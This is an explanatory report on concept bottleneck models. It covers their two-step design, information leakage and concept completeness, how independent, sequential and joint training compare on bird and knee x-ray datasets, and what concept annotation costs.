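# Concept bottleneck models and how they are trained

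## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first uses an input, such as a photograph of a bird, to predict a set of properties that people named in advance, such as "black wing" or "thick beak". It then uses only those predicted properties to predict the label, such as the bird's species. The named properties are the concepts, and the layer that holds them is called the bottleneck because all the information that reaches the final prediction has to pass through it. A person can read the predicted concepts, change one that seems wrong, and see how the final prediction changes. This is hard to do with an ordinary image classifier because the values in its intermediate layers don't correspond to named properties.

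*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the standard formulation, ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps an input x to k numbers, one per concept. The label predictor f maps those k numbers to a predicted label ŷ and receives no other input. Each training example needs both concept labels and a final label, but at test time the model needs only x. Concept accuracy measures how often g predicts the concepts correctly, and task accuracy measures how often f(g(x)) predicts the label correctly. g and f can be trained separately, one after the other, or together.

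In most versions, g is a large neural network built on a pretrained backbone that turns the image into features, while f is small and often linear. A user can therefore follow the reasoning from concepts to label, but the path from pixels to a concept such as "black wing" is as opaque as in any other neural network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, calls this selective interpretability.

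This report uses two datasets as running examples. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They also used 36,369 knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). Each x-ray has a four-level grade of arthritis severity to predict, and radiologists had scored it for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

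### A prediction worked through

A hypothetical model uses three concepts to decide whether a bird is a crow. Given a photograph, the concept predictor g outputs a real-valued score, called a logit, for each concept. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns each logit ℓ into a probability between 0 and 1. The label predictor multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts 1.

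| Concept | Logit | Probability | Weight | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 2.20 | 0.9 | +3 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| Red belly | 0.85 | 0.7 | −4 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Thick beak | 1.39 | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Constant | | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Crow score** | | | | **−0.3** | **+2.5** |

A score of −0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.43, so the model's answer is "not crow". The table shows that the red belly lowers the score by 2.8 points. A birdwatcher who sees in the photograph that the red patch is a berry behind the bird can set that concept to 0. The score then rises to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92, which changes the answer to "crow" without retraining. Replacing a predicted concept with a corrected value is called an intervention. The real CUB model does the same arithmetic with 112 concepts to score each of 200 species, and picks the species with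 the highest score. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who supplied the true values of just two of the ten concepts, and the error in the severity grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The example uses soft concepts, so f receives the graded values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. With hard concepts, f accepts only 0 or 1. Simple rounding would turn all three values into 1, giving a crow score of −1, or a probability of 0.27, and would lose the information that the red belly was doubtful. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) instead use the concept probabilities to calculate how likely each combination of zeros and ones is. They then apply f to every combination and average the results, weighted by those likelihoods. Here, the average over the eight combinations is 0.42, close to the soft answer, though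 the two need not be close in general.

Some models pass the logits themselves to f, as the CUB models of Koh and colleagues do under two of their three training schemes. This makes interventions awkward, because the sigmoid reaches 0 only at minus infinity and so no finite logit corresponds exactly to "certainly absent". Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's logit to the 5th percentile of the training values to mark it as absent, and to the 95th percentile to mark it as present.

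An intervention changes a value inside the model without changing anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing a patient's swelling would then not change the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still improve its prediction of the arthritis grade, because swelling is informative about arthritis. So when a user changes a concept and the label changes, she learns how f uses that concept, but not what causes the disease.

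### The assumption underneath, and how it fails

Predicting the label from the concepts alone makes sense only if they suffice for the task. Formally, the label y must be independent of the input x given the concepts c, which is written I(y; x | c) = 0 in information theory. This means that someone who already knows every true concept value would learn nothing more about the label by looking at the picture. Havasi and colleagues call this the Markovian assumption.

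It fails when the concept set leaves something out. Suppose, in an example that Havasi and colleagues use, that an animal classifier has only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so no label predictor can tell them apart from true concept values, however good it is. Completeness is the degree to which a concept set contains all the information needed for the label, and Havasi and colleagues define a score for it:

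C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score is the information the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information the concepts and input together carry about it. If the concepts alone supplied 3 bits about the species and the two together supplied 4, the score would be 0.75. A score of 1 means the assumption holds.

The other failure is leakage, in which the values that pass through the bottleneck carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) described it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, soon after the models became popular. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose training has pushed g to output 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail whenever the picture shows a cat, and 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail whenever it shows a dog. Every concept prediction is correct, since all the values round to "present".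 But a label predictor with weight +100 on fur and −100 on tail computes a cat score of +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, so it uses differences in the second decimal place to separate two animals that the concepts cannot separate.

If a user then confirms that a dog has fur by setting that value to 1, the cat score rises from −2 to 100 × (1 − 0.95) = +5, so a truthful intervention turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Someone reading the concept values couldn't have understood the original answer either, because it depended on a difference of 0.02 between two properties that the dog clearly had.

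*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the soft values ĉ add about the label once the hard concepts c are known. Since g computes ĉ from x, this quantity cannot exceed I(y; x | c), the information about the label that x contains but the concept set leaves out. This kind of leakage can therefore occur only if the concept set is incomplete. Another kind, in which the value for one concept carries extra information about another, can occur even when the set is complete.

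Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a defect. Havasi and colleagues argue that it damages both the explanation and the interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) responds in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that blocks all leakage will be inaccurate. He defends what he calls benign leakage, where the extra information is stored separately from the component that an intervention overwrites. The cat-and-dog model doesn't meet that condition, because a single number represents both "fur" and the hint about the species.

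### Where the idea came from

Computer vision researchers were predicting named properties as a step towards predicting a label more than a decade before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for attributes such as "smiling", "gray hair" and "eyeglasses". A final classifier then compared the attribute scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. The method reached 83.62% accuracy on a standard benchmark of faces, higher than any previously published result. Adding a second set of classifiers, which scored how much a region of the face resembled the same region on one of 60 reference people, raised accuracy to 85.29%. They added this set because many visual cues to identity are hard to put into words, which leaves a list of named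 attributes incomplete.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes for a different purpose, to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures. A person describes the new class by its attributes, and the system looks for images that fit the description. For example, a person can describe a zebra as having stripes and no paws, and the system can detect the stripes with a classifier trained on other animals. The paper's dataset, Animals with Attributes, paired more than 30,000 images of 50 animal classes with 85 attributes.

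End-to-end networks, which train every layer at once for the final label, increasingly replaced these systems, partly because they learn their own features. Kumar and colleagues built their classifiers on hand-designed measurements of colour, edges and gradients, with at most six such features per attribute. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, the distribution page for the animal images, offers them with six sets of features already extracted. The two-step procedure also had weaknesses, and *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, by Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, describes those of the method used by Lampert and colleagues. That method trains its attribute classifiers without regard to the final task, so they may predict attributes very well but classes poorly. It also treats attributes as independent of one another, which they generally are not.

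Koh and colleagues report that the defeat led to a belief that a model could have accuracy or readable concepts but not both. Concept-based models remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. Around 2018, deep networks with a concept layer began to reappear for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper contributed a general recipe, which is to resize one layer of any end-to-end network to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The features could now be learned, and the concept and label predictors could be trained together, which removed two of the earlier limitations. Koh and colleagues were also the first to study interventions systematically. The literature grew slowly at first and then very fast, and Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025.

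### What sets the design apart from its neighbours

Concept labels can enter a model in other ways, and the differences show up when someone tries to intervene.

A multitask network predicts both the concepts and the label from shared features. Training on the concept labels may well improve those features, but the label prediction doesn't depend on the concept predictions. If a radiologist changes the network's bone spur prediction for an x-ray to "absent", the predicted severity grade doesn't change.

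Another option is to give the label predictor both the predicted concepts and the original image. Correcting a concept then does have some effect on the label. But the network may also detect the bone spur directly from the pixels, so deleting it from the concept list may remove only part of its influence, and the radiologist cannot tell how much.

Another option is to train a network for the label in the usual way and look for the concepts afterwards. This is usually done with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict each concept from the network's internal activations. Probing leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but when Koh and colleagues tested it in 2020, it recovered the concepts less accurately than bottleneck models did on both datasets. On CUB, the average concept error was 0.09 for the probes and 0.03 for the bottleneck models. On OAI, the root-mean-square error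 (RMSE) was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would also have a low error. The F1 score is a better measure because it penalises both missed and falsely reported concepts. It was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues had rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1. By either measure, the ordinary networks had learned a good deal about the concepts without being trained on them, though clearly less than the bottleneck models had.

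Even a perfect probe that detects "narrow joint space" from the activations would not show how to change them so that only this concept differs, which Koh and colleagues consider a more basic problem. Without a way to make that change, nobody can check whether the network relies on the concept.

Later work has at least slightly weakened the link between concept training and intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network for a version of CUB with 22 concepts and picked 22 of its internal units. During training he overwrote those units with the true concept values and penalised the resulting label errors, but he never trained the network to predict concepts. It still responded to interventions. Its units also learned to track the concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC (the chance that a bird with the property scores higher than one without it) of about 81%, compared with about 94% for a bottleneck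 model with separately trained parts. The procedure still needs concept labels throughout training, so it doesn't help someone who has only a finished network.

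## How do independent, sequential and joint training differ?

A concept bottleneck model has two parts, the concept predictor g and the label predictor f, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them. All three use the same data, in which every input x comes with its true concepts c and label y. The methods differ in whether f learns from true or predicted concepts, and in whether errors in predicting the label can change g.

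### The three objectives

A loss function turns a prediction and the truth into a number that grows with the error. The concept loss L_C(g(x), c) adds up the errors on all k concepts, and the label loss L_Y measures the error on the label. For yes-or-no concepts and for species, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. For a graded quantity such as arthritis severity, it is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training adjusts the parameters of g and f to minimize the following sums over the training examples.

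| Scheme | Sum that g minimises | Sum that f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, minimised over f and g together |

Independent training fits the concept predictor g and the label predictor f separately. f learns from the true concepts and receives g's outputs only at test time. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and trains f on g's outputs for the training inputs. This lets f learn how reliable each predicted concept is. Joint training updates g and f together, and the label error passes back through f into g. g's outputs can therefore move away from the concept labels when this lowers the label loss enough to outweigh the added concept loss.

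In joint training, the weight λ determines how much the label loss must fall to offset a rise in the concept loss. With λ = 0.1, a change to g that raises the concept loss by 1 reduces the total loss if it lowers the label loss by more than 0.1. At λ = 0, the concept loss has no effect, and the model is an ordinary network with a layer of k units that have no assigned meaning. Koh and colleagues trained such a network for comparison and called it the standard model.

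At the opposite extreme, joint training with a very large λ approaches sequential training. The gradient that updates g is the sum of the label loss's gradient and λ times the concept loss's gradient. As λ grows, the label loss's share becomes negligible, and g approaches the predictor that the concept labels alone would produce. The concept loss doesn't depend on f, so λ doesn't appear in the update to f, and f keeps fitting the label to whatever g outputs. No value of λ gives independent training, because in the joint objective f always learns from predicted concepts.

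Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy on validation data among models that kept a high concept accuracy. This gave λ = 1 for the knee x-rays (OAI) and λ = 0.01 for the birds (CUB). The two values aren't on a common scale, because λ multiplies the squared errors of ten concepts in OAI and the cross-entropies of 112 concepts in CUB, so a developer has to search again for each new dataset.

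*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes λ easier to interpret by multiplying it by the running average of the label loss and dividing by the running average of the concept loss. If the label loss has averaged 2 and the concept loss 0.1, the concept loss gets a weight of 20λ. With λ = 1, the two losses then contribute about equally throughout training.

### Logits, probabilities and binary values

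The schemes also differ in the kind of number f receives. In the classification models of Koh and colleagues, the independent f trains on zeros and ones, while the sequential and joint f train on logits. Suppose g gives "black wing" a logit of 4 for one photograph and 8 for another, and f multiplies this concept by a weight of 3. With binary values, both photographs get the same contribution, because both values are 1. With probabilities (0.982 and 0.9997), the contributions differ by 0.05, and with logits they differ by 12. Logits thus pass on far more about how strongly g responded to each image, which can help f pick the right label but also leaves more room for leakage.

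On the birds, Koh and colleagues trained a second joint model with the same λ, but f received probabilities instead of logits. It misclassified 22.4% of test images, compared with 19.9% for the first, but responded better to interventions. Koh and colleagues suspect that it was less accurate because the sigmoid made it harder to train. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.018 at 0.982, so the label error has little effect on g once a concept prediction is confident. The model could also have been less accurate because the probabilities carried less extra information about the species. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

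### A worked example with one concept

In a hypothetical task with one yes-or-no concept, the label always equals the concept, and both values are equally common. The concept predictor g outputs 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The independent f trains on true concepts, which always agree with the label, so it learns to give label 1 a probability of 1 when the concept is 1 and 0 when the concept is 0. The sequential f trains on the outputs of g, which agree with the label only 80% of the time, so it learns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead.

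| | Independent f | Sequential f |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 80% | 80% |
| Mean squared error before correction | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy after correction | 100% | 100% |
| Mean squared error after correction | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared error here is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. Before any correction, the independent f is completely wrong (off by 1) in a fifth of cases, so its error is 0.20. The sequential f is off by 0.2 in four fifths of cases and by 0.8 in the rest, so its error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Once a user supplies the true concept, the independent f correctly predicts with certainty, while the sequential f still predicts as if the concept had a 20% chance of being wrong.

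Both versions pick the same label in this example, so only their confidence differs. With a second concept, their accuracies can differ too. Suppose the label still equals concept A, which g still predicts correctly 80% of the time, and g perfectly predicts a concept B that agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Suppose also that g's errors on A are unrelated to B. The independent f is trained on the true concepts, where A determines the label, so it follows A and reaches 80% accuracy. The sequential f is trained on the predicted concepts, where B matches the label more often than A does, so it follows B whenever the two disagree and reaches 90%. If a user then corrects A on every example, the independent model's accuracy rises to 100%, while the sequential model's stays at 90% because it still gives B more weight than A.

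The sequential f gains this advantage only if g is about as reliable on the training images as on new ones. A large network is often much more accurate on its training images, and an f trained on its outputs for those images will rely too heavily on the predicted concepts. It will then behave much like the independent f.

### The original comparison on birds and x-rays

For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues built g from ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, and retrained its last 12 convolutional layers. Their f was a small three-layer network. For the birds, g was a larger network, Inception-v3, and f was a single linear layer. Bird concepts are absent about nine times as often as they are present, so they gave present concepts extra weight in the concept loss.

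The table gives errors on held-out test data, measured as root-mean-square error for the x-rays and as the share of wrong predictions for the birds. The ± values are two standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Model | Grade error, x-rays | Species error, birds | Concept error, x-rays | Concept error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
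| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.031 ± 0.000 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 | | |
| Standard without the k-unit layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 0.173 ± 0.003 | | |
| Multitask | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.002 | | |

The independent and sequential models have practically the same concept errors because their concept predictors minimise the same sum. On the x-rays, the sequential model's average grade error is slightly lower than the independent model's, which fits the worked example, but the independent model's results vary so much between runs that the difference is uncertain.

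Independent and sequential training perform alike on the bird images. One likely reason is that the sequential f trains on nearly perfect concept predictions, so it can't learn which ones will be wrong on test images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) report that a sequential model trained on the same birds had much lower accuracy in testing than in training.

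Joint training made a clear difference only on the birds, where it closed about two thirds of the gap between the sequential and the standard model. It also lowered the concept error slightly, although its objective allows g to predict concepts less accurately if that improves label prediction. The concept error may have fallen because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. The species therefore determines all 112 concepts, and an update that helps g recognise the species usually helps it predict the concepts too. The x-rays have concept labels for each image, so two knees with the same grade can have different concepts. On the x-rays, the joint model's average concept error was slightly higher than the sequential model's, though within the variation between runs.

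### Why corrections reverse the ranking

To simulate interventions on the x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the radiologists' values one after another, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on the validation data. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but it was the best once they had replaced all ten concepts.

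The training objectives explain this reversal. The independent f was trained on true concepts, so every correction brings its input closer to its training data. The sequential and joint f were trained on predicted concepts, which are distributed differently, so every correction moves their input further from their training data. Knab and colleagues point out that a user who corrects a sequentially trained model doesn't necessarily know which values its concept predictor normally produces, so the model's response can be unintuitive.

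Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) repeated the x-ray set-up in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and measured the gain from correcting every concept. When they gave the f of an independent model the true values of all ten concepts, the grade error fell from 0.44 to 0.16. Most of the independent model's error therefore came from predicting the concepts.

A joint model can lose this benefit altogether. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the grade error. With so little weight on the concept loss, g could use the concept units mainly to convey the severity grade, and f learned to interpret those values. Substituting a true concept value then gave f a number that had meant something else in training. The bird model had worked with the same λ, so a developer can't tell from λ alone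 whether corrections will help.

On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour fixed every wing-colour concept. They chose the groups in random order and corrected only parts visible in the photograph. The independent model again gained the most. They suspect this is partly an artefact of the percentile values they used to correct logits, and the joint model responded better with probabilities, which supports this explanation. The simulation was optimistic because it assumed that the person never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike.

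The disadvantage of sequential training may matter less once a user has corrected every concept. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) followed the bird set-up of Koh and colleagues with a model that the survey by Knab and colleagues classes as sequential. The model's accuracy rose from 74.3% without corrections to 99.8% with every concept corrected. On this dataset, the training scheme probably affects how much the first few corrections help more than it affects the final accuracy. Those first few corrections matter most in practice, because no real user would check 112 concepts for each photograph.

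### What joint training can do with a single concept

Task accuracy and concept accuracy can both be high while f relies on something other than the concepts. To test for this, Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck, and repeated this for each concept. A single concept gives limited information about the severity grade, so a model that relies only on that concept should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they gave the independent model's f the true value of the same concept. The table averages their ten single-concept results.

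| Model | Mean grade error with one concept | Range over the ten concepts | Grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| f with the true concept | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Joint models trained with a single concept did far better than a predictor given that concept's true value. With only the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the predictor given the true value. Joint training with all ten concepts had an only slightly lower error of 0.42. Which concept the unit was supposed to represent also made little difference. The unit's value must have carried a lot of information about the severity grade that the concept doesn't contain.

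The joint objective makes this possible because a concept with a few possible grades passes through the bottleneck as a real number. Suppose g adds 0.05 to a concept's value when the arthritis is severe and subtracts 0.05 when it is mild. The shift adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared concept error, or 0.0025λ to the objective. A nonlinear f, like the small network on the x-rays, can learn to detect the shift and use it to predict the grade. If λ is larger, g can make the shift smaller and f can amplify it more. So in principle no finite λ rules out this leakage, although in practice noisy concept predictions and limits on the size of f's weights make it harder. In independent and sequential training, the label error never affects g, so training does not favor such a shift.

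Margeloiu and colleagues used the same λ of 1 as Koh and colleagues and acknowledge that their joint results depend on it. They conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that meets the original aims of concept bottleneck models. They regard the sequential models as close to a predictor given the true concept, and these models are indeed closer to it than the joint models are. But the sequential model had a lower error than that predictor for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other. An imperfect prediction of a concept was thus usually more useful than the concept itself, which is a sign of leakage, though less than in the joint models.

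### How sequential training leaks

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur even when g is trained without using label error. They removed all fours and fives from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and trained a model to classify the remaining digits as odd or even. The only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both were false for every image, so a predictor given their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but a sequentially trained model reached 69%.

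The concept predictor classified no image as a four or a five, but its probabilities still varied slightly between images. This variation followed the main dimension along which the images differ, with correlations of −0.72 for "is a four" and −0.67 for "is a five". That dimension alone can distinguish odd from even with 86% accuracy, and f learned to use it when trained on the probabilities. An independently trained f would have received two zeros for every training image and could have learned nothing from them.

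Sequential training stops the label from influencing g, but it doesn't limit what g's outputs contain. Each soft prediction depends on where the input lies relative to g's boundary for that concept, so it retains some information about the layout of the data. The label loss then trains f to use whatever part of that information predicts the label.

A second demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how much the type of concept output affects accuracy. They created data with two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts, and a label that the concepts only partly determine. A predictor that used the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9%, although its concept predictor was right only 87.0% of the time, and a network without concepts reached 99.3%. The concept predictor had barely changed the layout of the inputs, so f could predict the label almost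 as if it had the original inputs. The concept predictor's outputs were unrestricted real numbers. Passing them through a sigmoid lowered the sequential model's accuracy to 89.5%, still 15 points above the predictor that used the true concepts.

Leakage also grows with the number of concepts, even when they are meaningless. In a third demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by dividing the space of digit images with random planes, and again predicted whether each digit was odd or even. With one random concept, accuracy was 59.2% using the soft predictions and 55.8% using the true binary values. With 100 random concepts, it was 92.4% and 78.3%. The last figure matters for independent training too, because it means that high accuracy from true binary concepts doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones.

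Joint training leaks most readily when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three unrelated numbers for each example and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. The concepts recorded the signs of only two of the numbers. Those signs determine the label when they agree, but when they differ it depends on the third number, so the two concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Joint models with λ up to 0.1 exceeded 90%. With larger values of λ, accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network. Choosing λ for an incomplete concept set is therefore partly a decision about how much leakage to accept. Some later work changes the objective instead. For example, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a third term that limits the information each concept's representation can carry.

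### Mixed schedules and recent comparisons

Some researchers switch schemes partway through training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) train only g for the first half of the training passes, then train the whole model on the joint objective at a lower learning rate. They wanted the task performance of joint training, but had found that small malicious changes to the input could alter jointly trained concepts more easily than sequentially trained ones. Training g first lets it learn the concepts before the label can affect it. g can still drift during the joint stage, but the lower learning rate slows the drift by making each update smaller.

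*TRACE* (2026), which assesses from 3D scans how a brain tumour responds to treatment, uses the opposite order. It first trains the image encoder together with the concept and label parts, then freezes the encoder at the 50th pass through the data. This keeps the image features stable while the later parts finish learning. But the label has already influenced the encoder by then, so freezing it can't remove leakage that arose in the first stage.

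Concept-first schedules don't always improve the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested two of them on bird data, one with a gradual transition and one with two separate phases. Its concept integrity score, which concerns how the network's internal filters group by concept, fell from 0.617 without a schedule to 0.370 and 0.360 with them. The drop is large, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run and the score is the paper's own.

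Direct comparisons since 2025 have mostly found small differences between the schemes. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tried all three on photographs of manufactured products, some of them defective. Joint training performed about as well as independent training and was slightly better at telling defective products from normal ones, so the paper adopted it.

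*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, with hard concepts, joint training reached 65.0% accuracy on the bird task and independent training 64.4%. This 0.6-point gap is much smaller than the 4.1-point gap between the joint and independent models of Koh and colleagues, whose joint model passed on logits. This is expected if much of the advantage of joint training comes from passing on graded values, such as logits. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in other ways and both newer models are much less accurate than the corresponding models of Koh and colleagues.

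Sequential training has given similar accuracy on the bird dataset for years. Koh and colleagues reported an error of 0.243, or 75.7% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues obtained 76.5% using probabilities instead of logits, and the plain sequential model in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reached 73.0%.

Researchers use joint and sequential training equally often. Knab and colleagues surveyed the training schemes of 108 models and concluded that none dominates. A count of their table gives 50 entries with joint training, 50 with sequential and 18 with independent, including some that use more than one. Only five entries use all three, so most papers give no evidence of how another scheme would have performed.

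Sequential training is especially common in models built on CLIP, a vision-language model that can score how well a phrase such as "black wing" matches an image. Of the 35 CLIP-based entries, 25 use sequential training. These models often have only CLIP's scores and no true concept labels, which are required to train f independently.

### Which scheme suits which purpose

Independent training suits a model whose users will check and correct its predicted concepts, such as one that a radiologist uses to grade x-rays. The radiologist's corrections have the same form as f's training data, and f could not have learned to rely on hidden signals in g's output. Independent training requires true concept labels that nearly determine the target label, and the model's predictions are likely to be overconfident when nobody corrects the concepts.

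Sequential training makes sense when the concept scores come from a fixed model such as CLIP, or when few people will make corrections and f needs to account for unreliable concepts. Accounting for them properly requires fitting f to g's predictions on images outside g's training set. Although g is trained separately, the model's explanations still need caution, because f can exploit patterns in soft scores.

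Joint training is worth trying when accuracy without corrections matters most, particularly if the other schemes fall well short of an ordinary network, as they did on the birds. Before anyone relies on a jointly trained model's concepts, the developer should replace them with true values on held-out data and check that the error falls. The developer can also train another f on the true concepts alone. If the joint model predicts the label better than that f does with true concepts, its bottleneck carries information that the concept names don't describe.

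Switching between independent and sequential training takes little compute, because both use the same g, and only f, which is usually small, has to be retrained. A developer with true concept labels can train both versions of f and compare them after as many corrections as users are likely to make, such as zero, two or ten. Switching to or from joint training requires retraining the large network, g.

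## Where do concept labels come from, and what do they cost?

Fully annotating a dataset for a standard concept bottleneck model requires one value for each concept in each example. That is 11,788 × 112 = 1,320,256 values for the bird dataset (CUB) and 36,369 × 10 = 363,690 for the x-ray dataset (OAI). An ordinary classifier needs only one class label per image.

Papers on these models often call concept labels expensive but seldom give hours or prices. As a rough guide, an expert in the robotics paper *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) labelled 100 examples in two minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, for simple concepts such as "near". At that speed, full annotation would take about 440 hours for CUB and 121 hours for OAI. Real annotation is almost certainly slower, because judging a beak's shape takes longer and scoring a joint space requires a radiologist.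 At ten seconds per value, OAI would take a radiologist about 1,010 hours.

Labelling classes instead of images takes much less time. The species-level labels that Koh and colleagues used for CUB require at most 22,400 judgements (200 species × 112 concepts). At 1.2 seconds each, an annotator with a field guide could enter them in about 7.5 hours. Labelling by class works only where the class nearly determines the concepts, so it would not work for the x-rays.

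Even a small bottleneck can need many labels. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model with only six concepts to tell two sparrow species apart. Nearly all the annotation effort went into the concept predictor g, which they trained on 28,470 concept values, or 4,745 images if each image had all six. The label predictor f needed only 51 birds because it had six inputs and two classes.

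### Choosing concepts and detecting them

Full annotation combines two tasks that Knab and colleagues separate. The first is concept semantics, which means deciding which concepts the model will use and what each one means, and the second is concept grounding, which means connecting each concept to patterns in the data so the model can detect it. An ornithologist can name "hooked beak" in seconds, but someone must then judge whether each of 11,788 beaks is hooked. Most of the work is therefore in grounding, and a developer can keep an expert's list of concepts while finding a less laborious way to detect them.

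A top-down method starts from a list of concepts and then learns to detect them. A bottom-up method looks for recurring patterns in the data and then names them, which helps when nobody knows in advance which properties matter.

Researchers quickly moved away from human labels, as the table in Knab and colleagues' survey shows. Of the table's ten models from 2020 to 2022, eight used ground-truth labels for grounding and none used a language or vision-language model. Of its 49 models from 2025, 16 used ground-truth labels at least in part, while 26 used a language or vision-language model and no ground-truth labels.

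### Training with some of the labels missing

*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every training image has a class label but only a few have concept labels. For each image without concept labels, its model, SSCBM, estimates them by finding the concept-labelled images with the closest features and averaging their concept labels, giving closer images more weight.

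Suppose the three nearest labelled birds are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The weights are proportional to 1/distance, so they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first two birds have black wings and the third doesn't, the estimate for "black wing", called a pseudo-label, is 0.75.

Pseudo-labels alone don't show g where in the picture to look. SSCBM therefore makes a second estimate. It represents each concept by a vector and compares that vector with the image features at every location, which gives a heatmap. It averages the heatmap and marks the concept as present if the average exceeds a threshold. An alignment loss L_align penalises disagreement between the two estimates, and training minimises

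L = L_task + λ₁L_C + λ₂L_align

where L_task is the label loss, L_C is the concept loss on the labelled images, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Hu and colleagues report that SSCBM, trained with concept labels for 10% of the images, had an average concept accuracy 2.44 percentage points below the best fully supervised baseline over four datasets, and an average task accuracy 3.93 points below. (Their results for each dataset imply a task gap of about 3.8 points.) The gaps vary widely between datasets. The baseline was a concept embedding model, the design that SSCBM extends, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

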